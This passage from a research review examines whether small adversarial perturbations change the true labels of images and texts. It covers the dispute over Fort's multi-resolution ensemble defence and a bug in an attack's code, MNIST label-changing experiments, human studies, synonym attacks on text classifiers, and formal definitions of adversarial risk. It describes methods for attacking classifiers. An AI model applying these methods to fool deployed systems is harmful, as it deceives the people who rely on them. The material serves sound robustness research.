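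A more direct test would be to remove the invalid images from the data used to fit the scaling law, repeat the fit and see how far the floor falls. Bartoldson and colleagues report the benchmark score without those images but not a new floor. The scaling law is therefore consistent with label change, but most of the evidence for label change still comes from the three people's judgments.

### The dispute over a defence

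Stanislav Fort came to a similar view while defending his own method. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) presented it in *Ensemble everything everywhere* as a way to make classifiers robust without adversarial training. Their network receives an image at four resolutions at once, from 32 pixels wide down to 4, each with random noise and small shifts in position, contrast and colour. The idea came from the human eye, which makes constant tiny movements, so people never classify a single still frame.

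Fort and Lakshminarayanan also used predictions from the network's intermediate layers. An attack that changes the final layer's prediction for a picture of a dog to "car" often leaves the earlier layers' predictions at "dog". They combined the layers' scores with a rule they called CrossMax. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, and then each class's highest score from all of that class's scores. For each class, it then takes the median or, say, the third-highest score across layers instead of the average, so that a single layer with badly wrong scores can't determine the result.

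They reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, under AutoAttack at 8/255. The CIFAR-10 figure was close to the best on RobustBench at the time. They also noticed that perturbations against their network looked like pieces of the target class rather than noise. This led them to propose the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, that a model will be robust if the perturbations that fool it typically make sense to people.

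Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) replied in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the defence wasn't robust. Gradient masking means that a model gives an attack no useful direction to follow, so attacks such as AutoAttack can fail even though perturbations that would fool the model exist. They built an attack specifically for this defence and reported that it cut robust accuracy almost to zero.

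Their code had a serious bug. Fort (2025) explained in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack ran for up to 20 rounds, each starting from the previous round's result. The code limited each round's changes to 8/255, but measured them from the already perturbed image instead of the original, so the total perturbation could reach 160/255 after 20 rounds. When Fort ran the code, the total was 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and about 30.5/255 after four. Zhang confirmed the error by email in December 2024. Two days later, it was publicly acknowledged by Florian Tramèr, the senior member of the team, who had also led the earlier work on invariance errors.

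Zhang and colleagues published a corrected version in February 2025. With the perturbations correctly limited to 8/255, robust accuracy was 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. Fort's note gives a preliminary figure of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. The two results don't really conflict, because Fort attacked a stronger version of the network that used all 54 layers, while Zhang and colleagues attacked the demonstration code Fort had released. Zhang and colleagues also tested only 100 images, so their 14% has an uncertainty range of about 8% to 22%.

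Fort was right about the bug, and the original near-zero results were invalid. But the defence still lost most of its claimed robustness once the attack stayed within the limit. It scores 11% on CIFAR-10, far below the 44.04% of the adversarially trained model from 2018.

### Two pictures and a lecture audience

Fort also wrote in his note that when attacks within the budget fooled his stronger network, the perturbations "not infrequently" affected people in the same way. If so, some of these failures should not count as errors, and the benchmark should allow for perturbations that change what a picture shows.

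He offered two images as evidence. In one, the attack had changed the network's answer from "house" to "road", and in the other from "sea" to "mountain". In November 2024 he showed both to a lecture audience at EPFL, a Swiss university, with a short list of possible classes. Most of the audience chose the network's new label each time.

This is much weaker evidence than the study of the 2,629 images. The note doesn't report how many people took part, the vote totals or any answers for the unperturbed versions. Fort picked the two images from the attacks that had succeeded, so they can't show how common the effect is. People also chose from a short list, and a blurred picture of a house may look a bit more like a road than like any other option, even to a person who might not mention a road when describing it freely. Fort had an interest in the answer too, since he was defending his own method.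 Still, the two pictures suggest that an attack within 8/255 can sometimes produce an image that a room full of people will put in the wrong class.

In their corrected version, Zhang and colleagues accepted that some, but not all, of the perturbations against the defence look interpretable. Allowing for label change would still leave the defence with a low score. If 28% of its errors on CIFAR-10 were invalid images, the same share as for Bartoldson and colleagues' model, the defence would still be wrong on more than 60% of the test images.

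The low score is also a problem for the hypothesis that interpretable perturbations are associated with robustness. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had themselves found that when an attacker builds a perturbation as a sum of changes at several resolutions, it tends to look like an object rather than noise, even against ordinary pretrained classifiers with no special robustness. A perturbation may therefore make sense to people partly because of how the attack constructs it.

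Fort's view seems to have shifted more than once. In a forum post, *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* (2024), he wrote that no small modification would make a person mistake a cat for a rocket, even if an attacker had full access to the brain, and that such perturbations do not exist in general. Five months later he argued that perturbations of 8/255 sometimes change the class that people see. Both claims can be true if small perturbations can turn a house into a road in a tiny picture but can't turn a cat into a rocket. But in the 2026 paper with Salvatore and Ganguli, he went back to the usual scoring at 8/255.

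Nobody appears to have published a replication or detailed criticism of either human test, although Bartoldson and colleagues put some of their images online as a quiz and offered more on request. Since the images already exist, it would not be difficult to run a repeat with outside raters, a "none of these" button and the original photographs in random order.

The closest later experiment tested whether robust classifiers categorize pictures as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and had 60 people choose between the two classes. On pictures made to set a given classifier against another, that classifier matched people's choices about half the time, no better than guessing. The majority choice of the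 other participants matched them about 86% of the time. Because these pictures were not perturbed photographs, the result can't confirm or refute the count of 727. But Reznik and colleagues warn that a perturbation that works on both people and a robust network may reflect only a partial similarity between them. On the deceptive images, a network and at least two of three people gave the same wrong answer, which can happen even if they would disagree about many other pictures.

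## The view that no distance limit can protect the label

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for label changes among the images that their model got wrong, while Tramèr and colleagues looked among the images that models get right, where a robustness benchmark never checks for them. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that choosing a better budget would not solve the problem, because any limit on pixel distance either leaves out many harmless changes or lets in some that alter what the picture shows. The same five researchers had published a first version as *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019).

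### When distance and content disagree

One of their examples starts with an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. They replaced the bird with a pineapple, a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 19. They then added random noise of the same length to the original photograph, and the bird still looked like a goldfinch. A good classifier should change its answer for the pineapple but not for the noise, yet any limit on ℓ2 length either allows both perturbations or forbids both.

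Tramèr and colleagues describe this as a misalignment between the distance and the oracle, the ideal judge that knows every image's true class. A distance is aligned with the oracle if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. In symbols, for any three images x, x₁ and x₂:

$$\mathcal{O}(x)=\mathcal{O}(x_1)\neq\mathcal{O}(x_2)\;\Longrightarrow\;\mathrm{dist}(x,x_1)<\mathrm{dist}(x,x_2)$$

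Protecting the label is a demanding requirement for a distance. It would have to place an image of a horse in the snow closer to one of a horse in a dark stable than to one of a deer in the same snow. Pixel norms fail because most of the pixels in both snow images show snow.

The amount of change that an image can take before its label changes also varies. Tramèr and colleagues define it as:

$$\varepsilon^{*}(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

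The symbol ⊥ is the garbage class, so ε*(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation that gives the image a different proper class. Suppose ε*(x) is 20/255 for a photograph of a horse, and a perturbation of this size makes it a deer. If the norm is misaligned around this photograph, some larger perturbations leave it a horse. Brightening the whole picture by 30/255 is probably one of them.

With a budget below 20/255, a model can get a perfect score on this photograph and still change its answer when the picture gets brighter, a sensitivity error that the benchmark wouldn't test for. If the budget is above 20/255, the deer is inside the limit, and the model can only get a perfect score by calling the deer a horse, which is an invariance error. A single budget for a whole dataset can be too small for one image and too large for another, so it can have both problems. Jacobsen and colleagues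 found that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than other pairs.

A very small budget can keep labels from changing, since hardly any picture would look different at 1/255. On this view, though, a budget small enough to be safe leaves out many changes that people would ignore, so a model can pass the test and still fail on those changes. The argument alone can't settle whether 8/255 is safe for CIFAR-10, because that depends on the pictures.

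### Looking for a better distance

One could try to replace the norm with a distance that matches human perception. Tramèr and colleagues prove a lemma about this, that building a perfectly aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself. The proof goes in two directions:

- Suppose someone has an aligned distance. They keep one labelled example of each class, so ten images for CIFAR-10, and classify any new image by finding the nearest of the ten. If the new image shows a horse, alignment guarantees that the example horse is closer than the other nine, so the answer is always right.
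- Suppose instead that someone has a perfect classifier. They set the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier gives both the same class, and to 1 if it doesn't. This distance is aligned.

Anyone who had the right distance for the test could therefore get a model that passes it with almost no extra work, and vice versa. Yang and colleagues' nearest-image classifier uses the same idea with the ℓ∞ distance, which works only close to known images.

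The lemma concerns only a distance that is right for all possible images, but a benchmark just needs labels to stay the same close to its test images. An imperfect distance could meet that need much better than a norm without solving image classification.

Some norms also separate classes better than others. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compared several on MNIST and found that under ℓ0, ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and ℓ2, some digits of another class are closer to an image than a noisy copy of that image is. He preferred ℓ∞. In the closest pairs of different digits he showed, at least one pixel differs by almost the full range, so a modest ℓ∞ limit would prevent one digit from being changed into the other. But like Yang and colleagues' measurements, his comparison covers only images already in the dataset.

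Measures designed to match perception also have problems. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, examined structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and gives identical images a score of 1. By this measure, an image in which they had swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig was closer to the original (0.95) than a copy with random noise added (0.87). Slightly rotating and shifting a picture of a horse gave a score of only 0.36.

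### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues ran their experiments on MNIST because it was the only dataset on which models could withstand large perturbations. Their method for changing a digit's label doesn't use the answers or gradients of the models under test. For an ℓ∞ budget it works like this:

1. Take a test digit, such as a 1, and choose another digit for it to resemble. For a 1, this was always a 4 or a 7.
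2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize the training images of that other digit, within limits such as 20 degrees of rotation, and find the version closest to the test digit.
3. Move every pixel of the test digit towards that version, by no more than the budget.

The result is a blend of the two digits. The ℓ0 method, which limits the number of changed pixels, starts with the same search. It then groups the pixels that would change by more than half the range into patches, tries different combinations of patches, and uses an image generator to score how much each result looks like a real digit. The successful images differed from the originals in 26 of 784 pixels on average.

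One of the researchers also changed 50 random test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified and half altered. All of them agreed on 98 of the 100 unmodified digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two, so people had no trouble with the originals. By their rule of 70% agreement on a new digit, the researchers report these shares of changed labels:

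| Limit | Automated images (100 per limit) | Hand-made images (50) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| ℓ0 | 55% | not reported |

The jump from 26% to 88% makes sense given the pixel values in MNIST images. At a budget of 0.3, the editor can fade full ink to 70% strength and turn a blank pixel 30% grey. At 0.4, the ink can fade to 60% and the blank pixel can darken to 40%, so an erased stroke and a new one look much more alike. At 0.5 they could be identical, as Mądry and colleagues had pointed out. The most striking result therefore comes from a budget close to the one at which any digit could be erased.

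The automated figures may also be less strict than the 70% rule. For ε = 0.3, Jacobsen and colleagues report the same 21% in their table, but write in the text that 70% of evaluators agreed on a new digit for only 14 of the 100 images, and on the original digit for 74. For ℓ0, they report 55% in the table but 48 images in the text. The 2020 paper gives 55 in the text as well, alongside 34 unchanged images and 18 without a consensus, a total of 107 for 100 images. The higher figures probably count every image for which the most common answer was a new digit. Even 14% shows that the original label isn't safe at 0.3. For the 88% figure, the 2020 paper says explicitly that at least 70% of evaluators agreed.

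### What the models answered

Tramèr and colleagues then tested several models on the images with changed labels and measured how often each model's prediction matched the new human label. Binary-ABS, in the table below, is a robust model that reduces every pixel to black or white before classifying the image.

| Model | Agreement with people, ε = 0.3 | Agreement with people, ε = 0.4 | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 |
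|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 33% | 51% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 0% | 16% | 92% | 7% |
| Binary-ABS | 0% | 8% | 77% | 60% |

All five robust models tested agreed with people less often than the standard model did. But the ε = 0.3 column covers only about 21 images, and the standard network in the 2019 paper agreed with people on none of the ε = 0.3 images. A standard model's agreement with people on these images seems to depend a lot on the network.

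Tramèr and colleagues provided better evidence by adversarially training a series of networks with the same architecture, using budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training budget, the less often the network agreed with people about the altered digits. Even a network trained at 0.1 agreed with people less often than one without any adversarial training. A network trained at 0.2 also did worse than an undefended one on label changes at 0.3 and above, although protection against ordinary attacks barely extends past the training budget, as the drop from 92% to 7% in the table shows.

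They also tested the MNIST model with a certified accuracy of 87% at 0.4. The model comes from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), whose training method calculates how far any allowed perturbation could move the network's outputs and trains the network to keep the correct class's score highest under all of them. On the 100 automated images at 0.4, the model gave the original label for 96% and agreed with people on 63%. On the 50 hand-made images, it agreed with people on 12%, about the 10% expected from random guessing among ten digits.

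A model that always repeated the original label would score exactly 63% and 12%, because people's labels had changed on 37% and 88% of the images. So these two figures aren't evidence of any additional fault in the model. They do undermine the usual reading of the certificate, which is supposed to hold for the worst perturbation of each digit. A single label-changing perturbation is enough to refute that reading for a digit, and the researchers found one for 44 of the 50 digits they edited by hand.

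### How a model can be too robust and still score well

A model may ignore real changes to a digit and still read ordinary digits correctly. In a simple example from Jacobsen and colleagues, a classifier first rounds every pixel to blank or full ink. Most MNIST pixels are already close to one or the other, so rounding does little harm on ordinary digits, and perturbations smaller than 0.5 rarely affect the outcome. However, someone could add the missing strokes of a 4 to a picture of a 1, in a grey just below the rounding threshold. People would see a 4, but after rounding the image would be identical to the original 1.

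Tramèr and colleagues turned this idea into a small mathematical model. It has two classes, written z = +1 and z = −1, and every input is a list of numbers:

- The first number, x₁, is z/2. The oracle determines the class from its sign.
- The second number, x₂, is either z or −z. In the world at large it is almost unrelated to the class, but in the dataset it nearly always equals z.
- Each of the remaining d numbers contains a faint trace of the class, mixed with noise.

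The probability that x₂ equals z is:

$$\Pr(x_2=z)=\frac{1+1/k}{2}$$

With k = 100, which describes the world at large, this is 50.5%. In the dataset k is just above 1, and k = 1.1 gives 95.5%. The difference arises because people who build datasets leave out odd examples and tidy up the rest, which can strengthen a connection that is nearly absent elsewhere.

Suppose the budget is 0.99 and a classifier uses only the sign of x₂. An attacker would have to move x₂ by at least 1 to change its sign, so the classifier's robust accuracy is about 95.5%, leaving aside a little label noise in the full version of the model. But the same budget allows the attacker to move x₁ from 0.5 to −0.49, which changes the true class. For every input, the attacker can find a perturbation after which the classifier is wrong by the oracle's label, so its worst-case accuracy by that standard is 0%.

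The classifier with the best ordinary accuracy on this dataset has the opposite weakness. It also uses the d faint traces, so an attacker can flip its answer by shifting all of them slightly at once. The shift needed is proportional to 1/√d, so it can be tiny when d is large.

For MNIST, the researchers suggest that the amount of ink could serve as x₂. An 8 tends to have a lot of ink, so the number of pixels above half strength is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this dataset, although nobody would define an 8 that way. Perturbations of 0.4 don't change that number much because most pixels are close to 0 or 1. The researchers don't show that the certified model counts ink, but it must use some features of this kind, since its answers also withstand perturbations on new test digits.

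The training data doesn't expose the flaw because MNIST digits are all centred and straightened, and no two training digits of different classes are within the perturbation limit of each other. This separation, which Yang and colleagues saw as good news, also lets a classifier be far more robust than it should be without making any mistakes on the training set. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

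Ordinary attacks can miss this kind of flaw completely. Jacobsen and colleagues showed this with an artificial task in which a classifier must tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. Their classifier ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates but is right on nearly all test points. An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ignored coordinates, and the classifier's answer stays the same. An attack that keeps points on their own sphere and tries to change the answer never succeeds on the inner sphere, so the classifier would look perfect there.

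### From digits to photographs

The MNIST budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are roughly ten and thirteen times the 8/255 used for photographs in the CIFAR-10 benchmark. Digits can withstand changes of that size because they are mostly pure black and white, so the MNIST results are weak evidence of where labels start to change in a colour photograph.

Tramèr and colleagues did not run the experiment on photographs. They expected the same tradeoff to appear there once researchers could train strongly robust models, and pointed to a few suggestive results from other groups. A patterned perturbation of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class, while random noise of the same size is meaningless. On CIFAR-10, perturbations of 32/255 can blend one class into another, and some defences at the time aimed to resist perturbations of that size. Each size is four times the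 usual limit for its dataset.

The best evidence they cite is the human study by Sharif and colleagues, who recruited 399 people online. Each person labelled 25 images and saw only one of three kinds. Some saw unmodified images and some saw images from an ordinary attack, which the researchers had adjusted to be harder to notice. The rest saw images within the same limit that the researchers had made to mislead people as well as the model. For CIFAR-10, they made those by steering the attack towards low structural similarity with the original. For MNIST, a member of the team edited the digits by hand. The table shows how often people gave the original label:

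| Test | Unmodified | Ordinary attack | Made to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 0.1 (about 25/255) | 91% | 79% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| MNIST, 4 to 5% of pixels changed | 95% | 97% | 3% |

In the last two rows, the ordinary attack made no significant difference to people's judgments, but images made under the same limit for a different purpose misled them badly. A limit that looks safe under one attack can therefore allow label changes that the attack was not designed to find. The two CIFAR-10 rows also show that a perturbation's length poorly predicts how far accuracy falls. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.1 has an ℓ2 length of at most 5.5, yet it lowered accuracy more than perturbations of ℓ2 length 6 did.

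Tramèr and colleagues write that noise of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10. This slightly overstates the result, because the study measured how often people gave the original label, not whether they agreed on another. People again had to choose one of ten classes, and their confidence on a five-point scale fell from 4.45 on the unmodified images to 3.04 on the misleading ones, which suggests that many of the misleading images were ambiguous rather than convincing pictures of something else. By contrast, people were still confident about the hand-edited digits, at 4.19, and their majority vote was wrong on every one.

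A perturbation of 0.1 is also about three times the benchmark limit. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that attacks may be unable to fool people at lower limits. They add that lower limits may also prevent attacks from fooling the model, which is the dilemma Tramèr and colleagues describe.

A model can keep giving the same answer after a perturbation has made the image unrecognisable. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) made large perturbations to CIFAR-10 images that were designed to preserve the model's answer. At an ℓ2 length of 16, the model was still 100% accurate on the images he kept, while a second network recognised only 48.5% of them. Random noise of the same length reduced the second network's accuracy to about 15%, so here too equal distances did unequal damage. The effect occurred in both adversarially trained and ordinary models, so it isn't specific to robust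 training. The evidence about people is thin because only five took part in the pilot study. A length of 16 is also 32 times RobustBench's ℓ2 budget, and many of the images at that length are just coloured noise.

The case for invariance errors on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is still mostly theoretical. Bartoldson and colleagues' 727 invalid images suggest that some labels change within that limit, but none of these studies shows how often a model's prediction stays the same when people would label the image differently.

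### Word substitutions

Attacks on text classifiers have a similar problem. An attacker might replace words in a film review with near-synonyms until the model labels a positive review negative. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that text has no equivalent of a change too small to see, because a reader can always spot a different word. Attacks instead limit how many words they replace, or how far each new word may be from the old one in a numerical model of word meaning.

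Those limits often fail to preserve the meaning. One attack, TextFooler, turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and another synonym attack 2.70, both below the 4 that the researchers considered acceptable. They then tightened TextFooler's similarity limits until people agreed, on average, that the meaning was preserved, and added a grammar check. The attack's success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on each of five datasets, for example from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews. Removing the grammar check made little difference, so most of the fall came from the tighter similarity limits.

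A text can lose some of its meaning and keep its label, since a clumsy rewrite of a glowing review is usually still positive. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested the label directly. They had 378 people judge whether short reviews were positive or negative, including reviews altered by nine attacks. People gave the original label to 88.78% of the unmodified texts and 71.86% of the altered ones, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement. The paper describes the full 28% of altered texts that didn't get their original label as texts people would put in a different class, but people also disagreed with the dataset on 11% of the unmodified texts.

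Other human studies have mixed results. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), people gave the same sentiment before and after a synonym swap for 85% of original texts, but for only 71% of texts that an attack had selected as vulnerable. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) compares several attacks and concludes that they partly "cheat" by reversing the sentiment of the text itself. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) explains one way this happens. Some attacks use a language model to find words that fit the sentence, and "terrible" fits a film review as well as "wonderful".

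But some attacks on text do preserve the label. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), people labelled altered film reviews only 2% less accurately than the originals. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) found that people can write many successful attacks by replacing words without changing the meaning.

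The results of Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that the choice of replaced words matters more than their number. They found no correlation between the number of replaced words and how often people gave the original label, but they found large differences between attacks. People gave the original label to 87.5% of the texts from one attack, hardly less than for unmodified reviews, and to only 55.4% from two others, when guessing would have given 50%. The rate for TextFooler was 85.9%, despite its low scores for preserving meaning.

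## Which label counts as correct after a perturbation

It is easy to tell that a perturbation has changed a label when nearly everyone reads the new image the same way, as people did with many of the hand-edited digits. Small photographs leave more room for disagreement. Take an invented example, in which ten people look at a CIFAR-10 photograph and all call it a horse, as does the model. After an attack, six of them see a dog, three still see a horse and one sees neither. Whether the model should now answer "dog" or "horse" depends on the rule for the correct label:

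| Rule | Model answers "dog" | Model answers "horse" |
|---|---|---|
| The original label always stands | Wrong | Right |
| The label is what most people now see | Right | Wrong |
| The label is a distribution over classes | 0.6 of a point | 0.3 of a point |
| Without 70% agreement, the image has no label | Not scored | Not scored |

Leaderboards use the original label, while Tramèr and colleagues used the 70% threshold. Bartoldson and colleagues kept the original label if even one person confidently chose it, so this picture would probably still count as a horse under their rule.

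A simple majority also depends on who happens to take part. If people in general were evenly split between dog and horse, at least six of nine raters would still choose "dog" about a quarter of the time.

### The object and the picture

One reason to keep the original label is that editing an image file doesn't change what stood in front of the camera. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, come close to this argument. They define an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake, and stress that a mistake is not the same as a departure from human judgment. If the correct answer were by definition whatever people see, no one could fool a person with a picture. They compare this to prime numbers, since whether a number is prime doesn't depend on what people guess in a hurry. In their experiment,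 they counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the label people had given the unperturbed image.

Security provides another reason to separate the correct label from human judgment. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that some attackers are satisfied with any wrong label, and also mentions an attacker who uses makeup or prosthetics to impersonate someone. People looking at the camera image might name the wrong person too, but the system's owner wants to know who is really there. Similarly, malware is still malware as long as it does harm.

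In other attacks that Gilmer and colleagues describe, the original label and the human label must match for the attack to succeed. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a copyright detector, but the audience must still be able to watch the boxing. The security argument therefore favours the original label over the human one only when the attacker gains from deceiving people as well as the system.

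The argument from the object is also weaker for CIFAR-10 than for a security camera, because nobody checked the objects that were photographed. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) point out in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* that the "true" class in a benchmark is whatever most labellers or the dataset's creators decided, so the original label is itself a judgment about a picture. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that a perturbed image probably no longer corresponds to a photograph of any real scene, which makes its true class hard to define. They relied on their perturbations being too small to change the class for people with unlimited time, and wrote that anyone hoping to fool people with unlimited time would need a better source of truth than human labelling.

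The argument for using the human label is that the model has no information about the horse beyond the image's 3,072 numbers. If those numbers now form a picture of a dog, it seems unreasonable to expect the model to answer "horse", especially since it should answer "dog" for a photo of a real dog that looked the same.

But the pixels may still contain information that people don't notice. According to Yang and colleagues' measurements, a CIFAR-10 image perturbed by 8/255 stays much closer to its original than to any photograph of another class, so the original label is recoverable in principle. The human label is a better standard for software that sorts photographs by what they show, while the original label is better for a system that must identify what was really there. CIFAR-10 has no stated use that would settle the choice, but as a benchmark for recognising pictures, it seems closer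 to the sorting software.

### Three definitions of adversarial risk

Theorists ran into the same problem when they tried to define adversarial risk, the probability that an attacker can make a model fail. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions by what they compare the model's answer with. Let h be the model, c the function that gives every input its true class, x an original input, and x′ any input within distance r of it:

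$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{ER}}_r(h,c)&=\Pr_{x}\big[\exists\,x'\in\mathrm{Ball}_r(x):\ h(x')\neq c(x')\big]\\
\mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{PC}}_r(h)&=\Pr_{x}\big[\exists\,x'\in\mathrm{Ball}_r(x):\ h(x')\neq h(x)\big]\\
\mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{CI}}_r(h,c)&=\Pr_{x}\big[\exists\,x'\in\mathrm{Ball}_r(x):\ h(x')\neq c(x)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

- Error-region risk (ER) uses the true class of the perturbed input. If the majority decides the true class in the invented example, "dog" is right and "horse" is an error.
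- Prediction-change risk (PC) uses the model's own earlier answer. The model first answered "horse", so "dog" is an error and "horse" is not.
- Corrupted-instance risk (CI) uses the true class of the original. It treats x′ as a damaged copy of x whose label the model has to recover, so again only "dog" is an error.

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls the error-region risk "exact-in-the-ball" risk and the corrupted-instance risk "constant-in-the-ball" risk. The robust error behind the leaderboard scores is a corrupted-instance risk with the dataset's label as c(x).

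Error-region and corrupted-instance risk are equal when no perturbation within the limit changes the true class. Diochnos and colleagues call this condition truth proximity and give the example of a set of images that look alike to people. If the model also classifies every original input correctly, prediction-change risk equals the other two. Truth proximity is also the assumption that justifies a perturbation budget, so the choice between error-region and corrupted-instance risk matters only if the budget is too large.

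### When a perfect classifier fails the test

If a perturbation within the limit can change the true class, corrupted-instance risk counts some correct answers as errors. Gourdeau and colleagues show this with parity functions. Suppose every input is a string of bits, and its class is "even" or "odd" according to the number of ones. The string 1010 is even, but flipping its first bit gives 0010, which is odd. A perfect classifier labels the new string "odd", which counts as an error because the original was even. Flipping one bit changes the class of any string, so even if the attacker may flip only one bit, the perfect classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of 100%, while its error-region risk is zero.

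*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that when the attacker can reach every possible input, a constant function, which ignores its input, minimises corrupted-instance risk. For example, if the budget is large enough to turn every CIFAR-10 test image into the same grey square, the model can give that square only one label, which matches the original label of one image in ten. The best possible robust accuracy is then 10%, which a model can achieve by always answering "horse".

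Comparing a model's output with its own earlier output can also make the model look more robust than it is. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that output "yes" only if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule depends on 10 particular bits, and a model has learned a rule that depends on those 10 and 40 others. On random inputs both rules almost always output "no", so the model is about 99.9% accurate. By the paper's formula, changing the model's output takes about 25 flipped bits on average. Making the output wrong takes only about five, because the attacker only has to set the 10 relevant bits to 1, and about half of them already are. The correct output is then "yes" but the model still outputs "no", which is an invariance error that only the error-region definition counts.

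Diochnos and colleagues therefore prefer the error-region definition, as do Gourdeau and colleagues. But using it requires knowing the true class of every perturbed input, whereas corrupted-instance risk requires only the original's label. For photographs, an automatic method that always gave the true class would itself be the classifier that researchers are trying to build. Tramèr and colleagues' perfectly aligned distance has a similar problem.

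Training data may not determine the correct label either. Gourdeau and colleagues describe inputs whose first two bits always match in the data, but the class depends on only one of them, so no number of examples can reveal which one. If an attacker flips one of the two bits, the possible rules give different labels, and any model must have an error-region risk of at least 50% under one of those rules. Similarly, ordinary horse and dog photographs may not determine the correct label for a picture with features of both.

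Diochnos and colleagues reply that defining a quantity is separate from estimating it. Researchers could treat the leaderboard score as an estimate of error-region risk that is good when perturbations rarely change the correct label. That seems the most sensible way to read the scores, but researchers still have to measure how often labels change.

### Leaving out label-changing perturbations

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, suggest restricting the attacker instead. They introduce a reference classifier g, which for images is human vision, and allow only perturbations that leave its answer unchanged:

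$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\substack{\|\delta\|\leq\varepsilon\\ g(x)=g(x+\delta)}}\ell\big(f(x+\delta),g(x)\big)-\ell\big(f(x),g(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here f is the model, δ is the perturbation, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Subtracting the second term excludes errors the model makes without an attack.

In the invented example, the majority's answer changed from "horse" to "dog", so this perturbation isn't allowed and neither answer from the model counts as an error. The attacker has to find another perturbation that leaves the picture looking like a horse. The measure therefore counts sensitivity errors but not invariance errors, so a model that still answers "horse" when all ten people see a dog isn't penalized.

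Diochnos and colleagues describe this definition slightly differently, requiring the model's answer to be wrong for both the original and the perturbed image. The two versions agree when there are two classes, the case Suggala and colleagues work out, but can differ when there are ten. If the model answers "truck" for the picture that most people now see as a dog, the answer is wrong for both images, but Suggala and colleagues would still exclude the perturbation.

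They mainly aimed to challenge the claim that robustness must reduce ordinary accuracy. Under their definition, a classifier with the best possible ordinary accuracy also minimises any weighted sum of ordinary and adversarial risk. Under the usual definition, this holds only if no perturbation within the budget changes the best classifier's answer on any image in the data, which they call a margin condition. They tested this on artificial data with two groups of points two units apart and labels that were wrong 30% of the time. Training against perturbations of up to one unit kept the error at 30%, the lowest possible. With larger perturbations, the error could rise.

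Based on the human study by Sharif and colleagues, Suggala and colleagues thought that CIFAR-10 fails the margin condition at a budget of 0.1. They considered the usual smaller budgets an open question. Their reasoning treats people as the best classifier for perturbed images, but the best classifier for a dataset only has to be right on images that occur in it. Yang and colleagues' nearest-image classifier would meet the condition at 8/255 if the distances they measured hold for all such images. In principle, robust training might therefore not have to reduce accuracy, even if people see a different class after the perturbation. High standard and robust accuracy therefore wouldn't prove that the correct labels stayed the same.

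### Disagreement before any attack

Error-region and corrupted-instance risk both assume that every image has exactly one true class. To test how well this assumption fits ordinary photographs, Peterson and colleagues collected 511,400 human judgments of the CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image, and called the resulting dataset CIFAR-10H. Online workers each labelled 200 unperturbed images, choosing from the usual ten classes without a time limit. The researchers removed 14 of the 2,571 participants for mislabelling too many of the obvious images included as checks.

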